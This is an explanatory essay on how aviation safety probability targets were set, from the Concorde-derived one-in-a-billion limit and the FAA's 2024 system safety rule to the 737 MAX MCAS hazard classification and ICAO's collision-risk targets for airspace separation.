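Failures that do not affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no probability limit, and manufacturers do not have to calculate probabilities for minor failures. Each probability is an average per flight hour. An analyst estimates how many times a failure will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type and divides by the total hours they will fly.

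Under a separate test, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so a manufacturer cannot rely on one extremely strong part and leave out the backup. Other rules cover a few hazards for which this test is impractical, such as an engine bursting.

### From Concorde to one in a billion

When Britain's Civil Aviation Authority wrote the safety standard for Concorde, it put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them:

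1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million per flight hour

The authority made this the limit for all catastrophic system failures together. To check an aircraft against it, somebody had to analyse every such failure and add up the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. When it carried the Concorde standard over into its general requirements, it therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

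1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The British calculation started from the accident record of the time. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update*, a file of advisory committee papers, the main aim was to stop the growing number of critical systems from making serious accidents more likely. A new aircraft was to be no less safe than existing ones, much as the Dutch government later promised to hold the risk around Schiphol at its 1990 level. The calculation took no account of whether passengers found the existing level tolerable. It also set the limit as a rate per hour, so it allows twice as many crashes if airlines fly twice as many hours.

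At the limit for all system failures together, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year would have a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying each year, assuming any such crash would kill them. That equals HSE's benchmark for people living near a new nuclear power station. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would have a risk of 1 in 12,500. Both figures exclude accidents with other causes, including collisions, for which airspace planners have a separate target.

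### Why a hundred?

The committee called the assumption of 100 conditions "somewhat arbitrary" in its 2002 draft rule, and wrote in the accompanying draft guidance that the number "was assumed, arbitrarily". If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, their combined probability is three times the maximum the British authority intended, and if it has 30, the total is less than a third of that maximum. The rule applies to each condition separately, so a manufacturer does not have to show that the total stays below 1 in 10 million. HSE's limit for each nuclear plant has the same gap. An analyst might also be able to split one condition into two, each with its own full allowance.

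The effect is easier to see over the life of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. For one condition at the limit, the expected number of crashes is

75,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.075

which fits the official definition of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody anticipates in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. For 100 such conditions, however, the expected number is 7.5.

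The one-in-a-billion limit fits the definition less well for a very successful aircraft. A fleet of 5,000 would fly 375 million hours. The FAA also says that a calculated result up to three times the limit can count as "on the order of" one in a billion, and a condition at that rate would be expected about once in the life of that fleet.

In its draft rule, the committee answered a similar worry, that risks add up across different aircraft types, by saying that experience showed safety assessments were cautious enough to more than compensate. This is plausible for the hundred conditions too, since a backup can push the calculated probability of many failures far below the limit. But the original calculation also seems to have depended on engineers foreseeing every failure condition that might contribute to a crash, because an unforeseen condition would not be counted in the total or given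 a limit.

### A number outside the rule

The one-in-a-billion figure appears in an FAA advisory circular, not in section 25.1309 itself. The FAA included the British figures in the circular in 1982, revised the circular in 1988 and replaced it in 2024. The circular does not have the force of law. It describes one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another, but a manufacturer that wants to avoid a long argument with the regulator has good reason to follow the guidance.

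If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as proof that the failure is extremely improbable. The drawback of leaving the number in a circular is that the agency does not have to defend the number when it changes the rule.

### The working group

In January 1991 the FAA set up the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee to develop better regulations faster and with fewer of its own staff. The committee had 64 member organisations and met in public, but the working groups that did the drafting generally did not.

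In May 1996 the FAA asked the committee to bring section 25.1309 into line with its European counterpart and update the guidance. The job went to the System Design and Analysis Harmonization Working Group. The notice did not name the group's members, but described them as experts with an interest in the task. Anyone else could apply by letter, stating their interest and expertise, and the group's chair and two committee officials would review the request. The notice set aside no places for passengers and said the group's meetings would not be announced.

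The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents manufacturers, had people on the team. In October 1986 it had petitioned the FAA to change the same rule, so it helped draft the answer to its own petition. The draft accepted several of AIA's requests but did not fully adopt another, that analysts should allow for the chance that the crew or the circumstances would prevent a disaster. The FAA had no appropriate way to evaluate or quantify that chance.

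Everett Morris had also petitioned the FAA, three months before AIA did. He objected that people were calling single failures "extremely improbable" to leave out backup devices, and he wanted the regulations to define the probability terms. His petition drew two public comments and AIA's drew one. The FAA file contains a draft reply to both petitions, dated June 2002.

The working group's recommendations went to the FAA that August. The main change to the probabilities was the addition of a separate "hazardous" class, which Britain and Europe already had. The FAA's 1988 circular had classed everything between minor and catastrophic as "major", although its text implied a more severe subclass. It allowed major failures a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Under the draft, the limit for a failure that might kill a few passengers was a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million.

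Europe's new aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the group's changes in October 2003. The FAA did not, but the draft circular, known as the "Arsenal" draft, still became normal practice in the United States. Working groups had also given the FAA inconsistent advice on hidden failures, so in 2006 it asked for another group, which reported in 2010. EASA adopted that group's advice in January 2020. The FAA published its own proposal in December 2022 and the final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, on 27 August 2024.

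For about 20 years, therefore, manufacturers designed aircraft to criteria that the FAA had never formally adopted. The agency expected the final rule to cost manufacturers little or nothing because they already met the European version. That is a good argument for the rule, but it also shows that little was left to decide by the time the American public could comment.

### Single failures and hidden failures

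The 2024 rule explicitly bans single failures that would be catastrophic. The FAA had inadvertently removed this ban from section 25.1309 in 1970, but the industry had continued to follow it. The rule also defines "extremely improbable" and the other probability terms in words, as Morris had requested 38 years earlier.

The most important addition deals with hidden failures, which nobody notices when they occur. They matter because an average can conceal them. Suppose a backup lock has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, and the main lock fails once in 10 million hours. The average probability of losing both is

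1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

so the design passes the usual test. Yet one aircraft in a hundred is flying without a working backup. The numbers could also be the other way round. If the hidden fault has a 1 in a million chance of being present and the remaining lock fails once in 1,000 hours, the average is still one in a billion. But anyone on an aircraft with the hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every hour.

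Under the 2024 rule, manufacturers first have to eliminate hidden failures as far as practical. If a hidden failure and one other failure could still combine to destroy an aircraft, the design has to meet two further limits:

- The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000.
- Once it is present, the chance of the second failure must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

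The first limit rules out the first design, and the second limit rules out the second design. A design exactly at both limits would average 1 in 100 million, so it would still have to improve to reach one in a billion. The 1 in 1,000 limit is in the binding rule, while the one-in-a-billion figure remains in the circular.

The FAA illustrates the problem with the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004. Two failures, one of them hidden, together affected a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. Regulators then required a third lock, so that three failures would have to coincide.

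The 2024 rule also makes inspections a formal condition of airworthiness when a safety calculation relies on them. The FAA's example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. A mechanism that controlled the aircraft's pitch had worn out because it was not lubricated enough.

### What commenters won and lost

Most of the comments the FAA discusses came from manufacturers, their trade associations and foreign regulators. Almost all the organisations wanted the rule closer to the European one, and the FAA largely agreed.

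The FAA had proposed a general limit of 1 in 1,000 between inspections for every significant hidden failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would apply even to systems with several layers of backup. The FAA moved the general limit to the circular. It also exempted designs that meet the main safety targets even after the hidden failure has happened. That exemption is sensible because such a design does not depend on finding the fault in time.

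Manufacturers also persuaded the FAA to drop a note saying that the "small number" of deaths in the definition of a hazardous failure meant one. The circular defines the "multiple fatalities" of a catastrophic failure as two or more, so a failure that kills two people can now fit either class. The permitted probabilities for the two classes differ by a factor of 100. The FAA will continue to let manufacturers interpret "small number" according to the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

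Canada's regulator wanted any failure that could kill someone to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, partly because the definition would no longer match Europe's. It also rejected a request from two trade associations and the manufacturer Gulfstream to limit the definition of a hazardous failure to people on board, so the definition still covers risks to ground crew.

*Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an article on the website MathPages, complains that the FAA made an important change after public comment closed, rewriting the circular's method for averaging probabilities. It says the new formula for hidden failures cannot be calculated as written. MathPages has a strong view of its own on the correct method. The article also notes that the circular is optional, so manufacturers can propose to keep using the earlier formula.

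### Showing that something almost never happens

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours, so nobody can confirm the one-in-a-billion figure by observation before approving a design. The early targets for nuclear reactors had the same problem. Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts, and the result can be wrong, as it can for reactors, if one cause makes several parts fail.

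Suppose two hydraulic systems each fail once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both in the same hour is about 1 in 900 million, which is close enough to the limit to pass. But if one in every thousand failures of the first system also disables the second, for example because a burst tyre cuts both pipes, that adds

1/30,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 30 million per flight hour

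or about 33 times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes, including equipment installed too close together and errors in manufacturing or maintenance. It treats failures that they cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

The working group's 2002 list of probabilities for these calculations also had "no accepted standard data" for some events, including lightning strikes, engine fires and cargo fires. For these, a manufacturer had to justify its own value or assume that the event would happen.

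The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often crews or mechanics make mistakes. Analysts can assume that a crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response does not overload them. The manufacturer classifies the severity of each failure before anyone calculates its probability, a step that proved critical for the Boeing 737 MAX.

The FAA acknowledged the limits of analysis most clearly in its rules for jammed flight controls. Manufacturers could once argue that a jam was extremely improbable, but they generally could not show it, except for a very short time before landing. They must now assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still land safely. For jams just before touchdown, when there is no time to recover, they must minimise the risk as far as practical.

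For thrust reversers, the agency moved in the opposite direction. The old rule required an aircraft to remain controllable if a reverser deployed in flight. Manufacturers may now show instead that such a deployment is extremely improbable, an argument the FAA had already accepted for many designs. Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three deployments in the previous year. The FAA replied that these had been false warnings or failures of one lock that a second lock had contained.

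In June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a FedEx MD-11 cargo aircraft. The FAA had not certified that aircraft's reversers on reliability alone, although Boeing had later relied on a reliability analysis for some flight conditions. This is only one event on an older design, but such an analysis is supposed to rule out this kind of event.

### Software

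The calculation does not work for software errors. Engineers can estimate the rate at which a pump wears out, but a program with an error in it goes wrong whenever the triggering conditions arise. Adding identical computers does not help, because they all run the same faulty program. Testing every possible state of a complex system is also impossible or impractical.

The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance" instead of a probability. Developers follow a planned process of specifying, checking and testing the software, which must be more rigorous when an error could have worse effects. The FAA recognises detailed standards for this from two industry bodies, RTCA and SAE. Using this approach is more honest than inventing a failure rate, but it measures the work developers have done, and nobody knows whether even the most rigorous process produces software as reliable as hardware that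 meets the one-in-a-billion target.

### The accident record

The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. The circular gives no accident figures to support this. The Schiphol evaluations found that flying has become safer, but their figures cover accidents of every kind and do not show whether system failures have stayed below 1 in 10 million flight hours. It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the number itself, since the FAA applied it together with engineering judgement and the ban on single failures.

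### Experts, harmony and passengers

The case for leaving these rules to experts is strong where the questions are technical. Few people outside the industry could have spotted that hidden failures don't show up in an average, or worked out how to limit them. Common international rules also help, because manufacturers sell the same aircraft all over the world and two different rules can double the paperwork without making anyone safer.

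However, harmonisation makes it hard for any one country to be stricter. The FAA proposed simpler and in some cases more cautious criteria for how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. It dropped most of them after manufacturers and foreign regulators asked it to match the European text, and it noted that its existing criteria had worked well. Once EASA has adopted a rule, an American who comments on the FAA's version is asking for a difference that nearly everyone else in the process wants to avoid.

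The public could comment on the 2022 proposal, but that debate was about definitions, wording and hidden failures, and the values for the main classes remained those set by the Concorde programme. Closed working groups are a reasonable way to decide how to analyse a thrust reverser, but a poor way to decide how many crashes from system failures people should tolerate as air traffic grows. The FAA has not asked the public that question either, and it says the numbers in its circular are not accident-rate goals.

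## The Boeing 737 MAX: who classified the hazard

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to failures that somebody has classified as catastrophic. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, its engineers classified a malfunction of one flight-control function as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The malfunction contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

### One sensor and two crashes

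The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one of them was enough to activate MCAS. It worked only when the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

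Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the stabiliser pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered most of these movements, but not all of the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

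During Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right one's. The crew apparently switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest they later switched the trim back on. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

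A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency. They also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving.

### How Boeing arrived at "major"

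In late 2012 Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator. At that stage MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing classified the hazard as major because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the column and promptly use the trim switches to relieve the force.

Boeing also assumed that they would do this quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that manufacturers seemed to use these figures as design assumptions too. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

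4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome.

The review team found no studies supporting the guidance. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when they expected the event. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect one.

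The simulation also left out the cause of the malfunction, because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

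The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but he used the trim switches only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The second time, he took eight seconds. KNKT found this understandable because he was reacting to the force on the column and had never been told about MCAS.

### What the classification required

Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 hours. If the resulting malfunction is classified as major, the limit is once in 100,000 hours, and MCAS passes with one sensor. If it is classified as hazardous, the limit is once in 10 million hours, and MCAS fails by a factor of 50. If it is classified as catastrophic, MCAS fails however reliable the sensor is, because no single failure may be catastrophic. If the design required two independent sensors to agree, both would give a false reading in the same hour only about once in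 40 billion hours.

The major classification also meant Boeing did not have to do a fault tree analysis or a systematic review of how each component could fail. Manufacturers generally have to do these detailed studies only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. KNKT argued that the component review could have revealed the weakness of relying on a single sensor.

Boeing did classify an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in some unusual flying conditions. It then multiplied the probability of the malfunction by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions:

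1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

A function that malfunctioned once in 10,000 hours could therefore meet the hazardous limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not standard practice and that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Some offshore operators had lowered their refuge figures in a similar way.

In a separate analysis of sensor failures, Boeing considered only the worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already regarded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which happened on both accident flights.

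### Four times the authority

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and raised the maximum stabiliser movement at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. Under the original limit, the stabiliser stopped after about two seconds even if the pilot did nothing, but after the change the result depended much more on how quickly the pilot used the trim switches.

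| At 0.27 degrees a second | Original version | 2016 version, low speed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach the maximum | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Movement if the pilot stops it after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement if the pilot stops it after 8 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.2 degrees |

Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing reassessed the hazard. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated it in the simulator and that the classification stayed the same. KNKT found that the simulations of an unwanted activation never included the full 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software versions with the low-speed function. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the safety assessment needed no revision.

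Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations. They judged these no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilots would fully correct the trim each time. On the Lion Air flight, the corrections became too small, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds. Certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, briefly and with both hands. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

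### What Boeing employees approved for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to companies, and in 2009 it authorised a unit inside Boeing to do this work. Boeing selected the unit's members. On the FAA's behalf, they could find that a new design complied with the safety rules, check that parts matched the design and issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft. At the time of the review, the unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, who also had to review the work the FAA had not delegated.

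At the start of the MAX project, the FAA delegated to Boeing the acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance. It delegated more of them later. The FAA initially kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS but then delegated those too, so Boeing employees decided whether to accept Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS.

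Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the certification documents did not make clear which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out the details of important assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

In early 2016, the description of MCAS was also dropped from the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. According to KNKT, one purpose of MCAS was to make the aircraft handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots of the older model would not need simulator training.

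In a 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the House transport committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". The Joint Authorities Technical Review described fragmented documents and poor communication but did not accuse Boeing of concealment. It also found signs of undue pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work, who had to try to resolve problems inside Boeing before taking them to the agency.

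FAA staff had warned about delegation before the MAX entered service. A month before the FAA certified the aircraft, the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME published *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017), which opposed a plan to cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement from about 40 percent to 15. The unions had an interest in keeping this work for their members, but they could also point to dangerous design errors that FAA engineers had caught on other aircraft.

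### The crashes the FAA expected

The FAA did not ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered that the flight manual include instructions for recognising the problem and switching off the electric trim. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, or about one every three years.

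Peter DeFazio, the chairman of the House transport committee, made the estimate public a year later. He pointed out that it assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the new instructions and respond correctly within ten seconds. Even with this optimistic assumption, the FAA's estimate was about 40 times what the certification standard allowed. A failure exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would cause an expected 0.4 crashes over the life of a fleet of 5,000 aircraft.

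The FAA uses such estimates to decide how long operators may keep flying before they must correct a fault, comparing the risk during that period with a guideline. In this case it relied on the revised manual while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that after a fatal accident the FAA should allow only 10 to 25 percent of the usual risk while a correction is pending.

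### Would another reviewer have stopped it?

There is good evidence that many independent reviewers would have accepted the assumptions. The assumptions followed FAA guidance, and the NTSB was concerned that other manufacturers might have relied on similar ones. European and Canadian regulators had also reviewed how Boeing developed the MAX. The strongest evidence is that the FAA's own analysts still assumed nearly all crews would respond correctly after one crew had failed to save its aircraft.

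But a reviewer could have accepted the four-second guidance and still objected to the 2016 version of MCAS, because it could move the stabiliser four times as far as before, could activate repeatedly and depended on one sensor. In its own instructions for safe design, Boeing told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or add protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots to deal with it.

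The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column. The review made this judgement with hindsight, but it identified a specific check that the FAA did not make.

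Delegation alone does not explain the failure, since an FAA engineer with the same incomplete documents might also have accepted "major". The review team thought that extensive delegation could be safe with adequate oversight. The failure more likely had a combination of causes. FAA guidance made the classification easy to justify, and the people best placed to challenge it worked for Boeing, which would have had to redesign the system if they succeeded. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed a combination of faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient FAA oversight.

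### The 2020 act and later changes

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once each time the angle of attack became too high. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed the assumptions and the delegation.

Under the act, the FAA must review and validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their systems and use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at the large manufacturers.

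The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments also responded to an old complaint. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the agency to issue it quickly, because the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The rule would not necessarily have caught the problem with MCAS, because it still bans single failures only when their effects would be catastrophic, and the manufacturer still proposes the classification.

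The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The FAA visibly took away a different kind of approval from Boeing, the issuing of airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. It took over this work for all new MAX aircraft in November 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the work, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years.

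An airworthiness certificate confirms that a newly built aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The inspection for the certificate can catch a badly fitted part, but MCAS and its single sensor were in the approved design, so an FAA inspector would have had no reason to reject either of the aircraft that crashed because of them.

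## Airspace separation: collision-risk targets set through ICAO

The limits on system failures do not cover collisions between aircraft. Controllers prevent these by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Over an ocean, several countries have to agree on that distance, which they do through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Since the 1960s, ICAO's experts have estimated the collision risk at a proposed distance and compared it with a target level of safety, the highest collision risk per flight hour that airspace planners will accept.

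### Airlines against pilots over the North Atlantic

In the 1960s, jets crossed the Atlantic on parallel tracks, mostly beyond radar range. Closer tracks would have let more flights use the routes with the best winds. Airlines wanted the resulting savings, but pilots doubted that navigation was accurate enough for closer spacing. The 1975 paper *An Aircraft Collision Model* describes a confrontation between the two groups.

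*An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems*, a British paper of 1965, concluded that no immediate change would be safe, but that better navigation could allow a spacing of 90 nautical miles (167 km). According to Hansard (1966), ICAO had set a spacing of 90 miles for flights above 29,000 feet by March 1966, and jets flying lower could ask for 120. ICAO's *Activities of the European Office from 1965 to 1971* describes a stalemate. ICAO's Council had set up the North Atlantic Systems Planning Group in 1965, and the group had to find conditions under which everyone would accept closer tracks.

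Observation could not settle the argument, because collisions were too rare for a count to be useful and crews' sightings of stray aircraft were not much better as evidence. *Assessment of changes in collision risk of North Atlantic air traffic*, another British study of 1965, found that even a severe rise in collision risk would not show up in the number of sightings. P. G. Reich, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, developed a way to calculate the risk instead.

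According to the 1975 paper, the analysis led to a redesigned system that gave each side at least what it had first asked for. The pilots' international federation, West Germany and Sweden were still sending comments on the planning group's work in December 1968 (ICAO, 1968).

### Reich's model

A simplified version of Reich's model multiplies three quantities. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) gives values for aircraft flying in opposite directions along the same route, 1,000 feet apart in height.

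| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Passings per aircraft in each flight hour | 2.5 |
| Chance that two passing aircraft overlap sideways | 0.058 |
| Chance that they have lost the 1,000 feet between them | 1.7 in 100 million |

2.5 × 0.058 × 1.7/100,000,000 = about 2.5 in a billion per flight hour

The full model also allows for the size and speed of the aircraft, which changes this result by only a few percent. It counts each collision as two fatal accidents, one per aircraft. For parallel tracks, analysts use the same method but start with the chance that an aircraft strays sideways onto the next track.

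The result matches ICAO's target for this kind of risk because the experts chose the target first. They then forecast how busy the airspace would become, calculated how accurately aircraft would have to hold their height to meet it, and turned the answer into a performance standard. For example, fewer than 2 in 1,000 height errors may exceed 300 feet.

In the model, better navigation can raise the risk of collision. Two aircraft at the same height by mistake are more likely to collide if both are exactly on the centreline of the route. Halving the typical sideways error roughly doubles the chance of overlap.

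Crews over the North Atlantic are supposed to choose at random between the centreline and lines one or two miles to its right. Two crews flying in the same direction who do this end up on the same line a third of the time. But ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) shows one airline flying one mile to the right 99.9 percent of the time, so two of its aircraft on the same track would almost always share a line.

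### Where the target came from

The British paper of 1965 argued that the acceptable collision risk had to be related to airworthiness criteria. It adopted an accident rate of 1 in 10 million, the same number as Concorde's limit for system failures. The planning group discussed an acceptable level of risk in 1966 (ICAO, 1966), and by June 1968 it was considering a target level of safety together with costs and benefits (ICAO, 1968).

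The present numbers come mainly from a later study of vertical separation. From 1982, ICAO's Review of the General Concept of Separation Panel coordinated work by Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries. Their main method was to project worldwide accident records forward to about 2000, allowing for improvement, and assign vertical collisions a share of the total. Some of the work instead started from the number of years between collisions and adjusted the target until that interval seemed acceptable.

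The resulting values ranged from 1 to 10 in a billion flight hours. In 1988 the panel used 2.5 in a billion to judge whether aircraft could hold their height well enough. The accident records had narrowed the choice only to that tenfold range, and the experts made a value judgement about what interval between collisions was acceptable. They made it on behalf of passengers, but the manual does not mention consulting any.

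For en-route systems introduced after 2000, ICAO's guidance recommends a limit of 5 accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension. Aircraft can lose their spacing vertically, sideways or along the track, so the three limits add up to 15 per billion. That is about a seventh of the 1965 figure, if the British paper also meant accidents per flight hour. At 15 per billion, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year would have a 1.5 in a million chance of dying in such a collision each year.

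Planners can meet each target separately without examining the total risk. In 2025 the North Atlantic oversight group decided to adopt a combined estimate for vertical and lateral risk (ICAO, 2025). The European document *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* identifies many gaps and inconsistencies among aviation's targets when other accidents, such as runway collisions, are included.

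### Halving the vertical distance

Pressure altimeters become less accurate at greater heights. In 1960 ICAO therefore doubled the vertical separation between aircraft above 29,000 feet to 2,000 feet, and it made that boundary global in 1966. Fuel shortages in the 1970s gave states a strong reason to reconsider, because a return to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet would increase the number of usable levels from 7 to 13, so more aircraft could fly at efficient heights. The North Atlantic was the first region to make the change, on 27 March 1997.

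The panel's target of 2.5 in a billion covered only technical risk, meaning errors by the equipment that measures and holds an aircraft's height. It left out pilots who climb without permission, controllers who misinform each other, turbulence and emergencies. In its first guidance, ICAO told regions only to keep these other risks from increasing. The North Atlantic planning group wanted a number for them too, so it adopted an overall target of 5 in a billion for vertical collisions from any cause. Other regions then applied the same figure. If technical risk is at its limit, half of the overall target remains for the other risks.

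Panels of experts propose such values but do not make the final decision. Recommendations from one regional meeting, for example, went to ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, and some measures also needed approval from the ICAO Council, which consists of member states (ICAO, 1976). Regions set the overall vertical target by agreement, taking ICAO's guidance into account.

The regional planning group is then accountable for the result. It must review the airspace every year and, according to the manual, "should initiate remedial actions" if the risk exceeds the target. The manual sets no deadline and does not require anyone to restore the old separation.

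The rules for individual aircraft are stricter. If monitoring shows that an aircraft holds its height poorly, the national authority can suspend or revoke the operator's approval to use the reduced separation. Depending on national law, controllers can also refuse clearance to aircraft that do not meet the requirements.

### What the monitoring agencies found

Regional monitoring agencies collect reports of deviations and publish risk estimates. In the North Atlantic, ICAO's published estimates for 2021 were within the target in both dimensions, but the vertical risk has exceeded the target every year since.

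| Year | Vertical risk, per billion flight hours | Lateral risk, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| 2023 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 22.0 | 4.9 |

At 2025 traffic levels, the vertical target allows one fatal accident about every 83 years. Since a collision counts as two accidents, that means one collision every 167 years. The 2025 estimate corresponds to one about every 38 years.

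ICAO's *North Atlantic Annual Safety Report* (2024) attributes that year's fall in lateral risk partly to fewer long deviations and partly to a new calculation method that accounted for sideways offsets.

Elsewhere the results for 2025 were mostly better. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) puts the vertical risk at 5.67 in a billion for the Pacific, slightly above the target, and 1.55 for Asia. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), from the region's monitoring group, gives 2.2 for Australia and its neighbours and 0.92 for China. SATMA, the monitoring agency for the corridor between Europe and South America, provisionally estimated the risk there at about 0.14.

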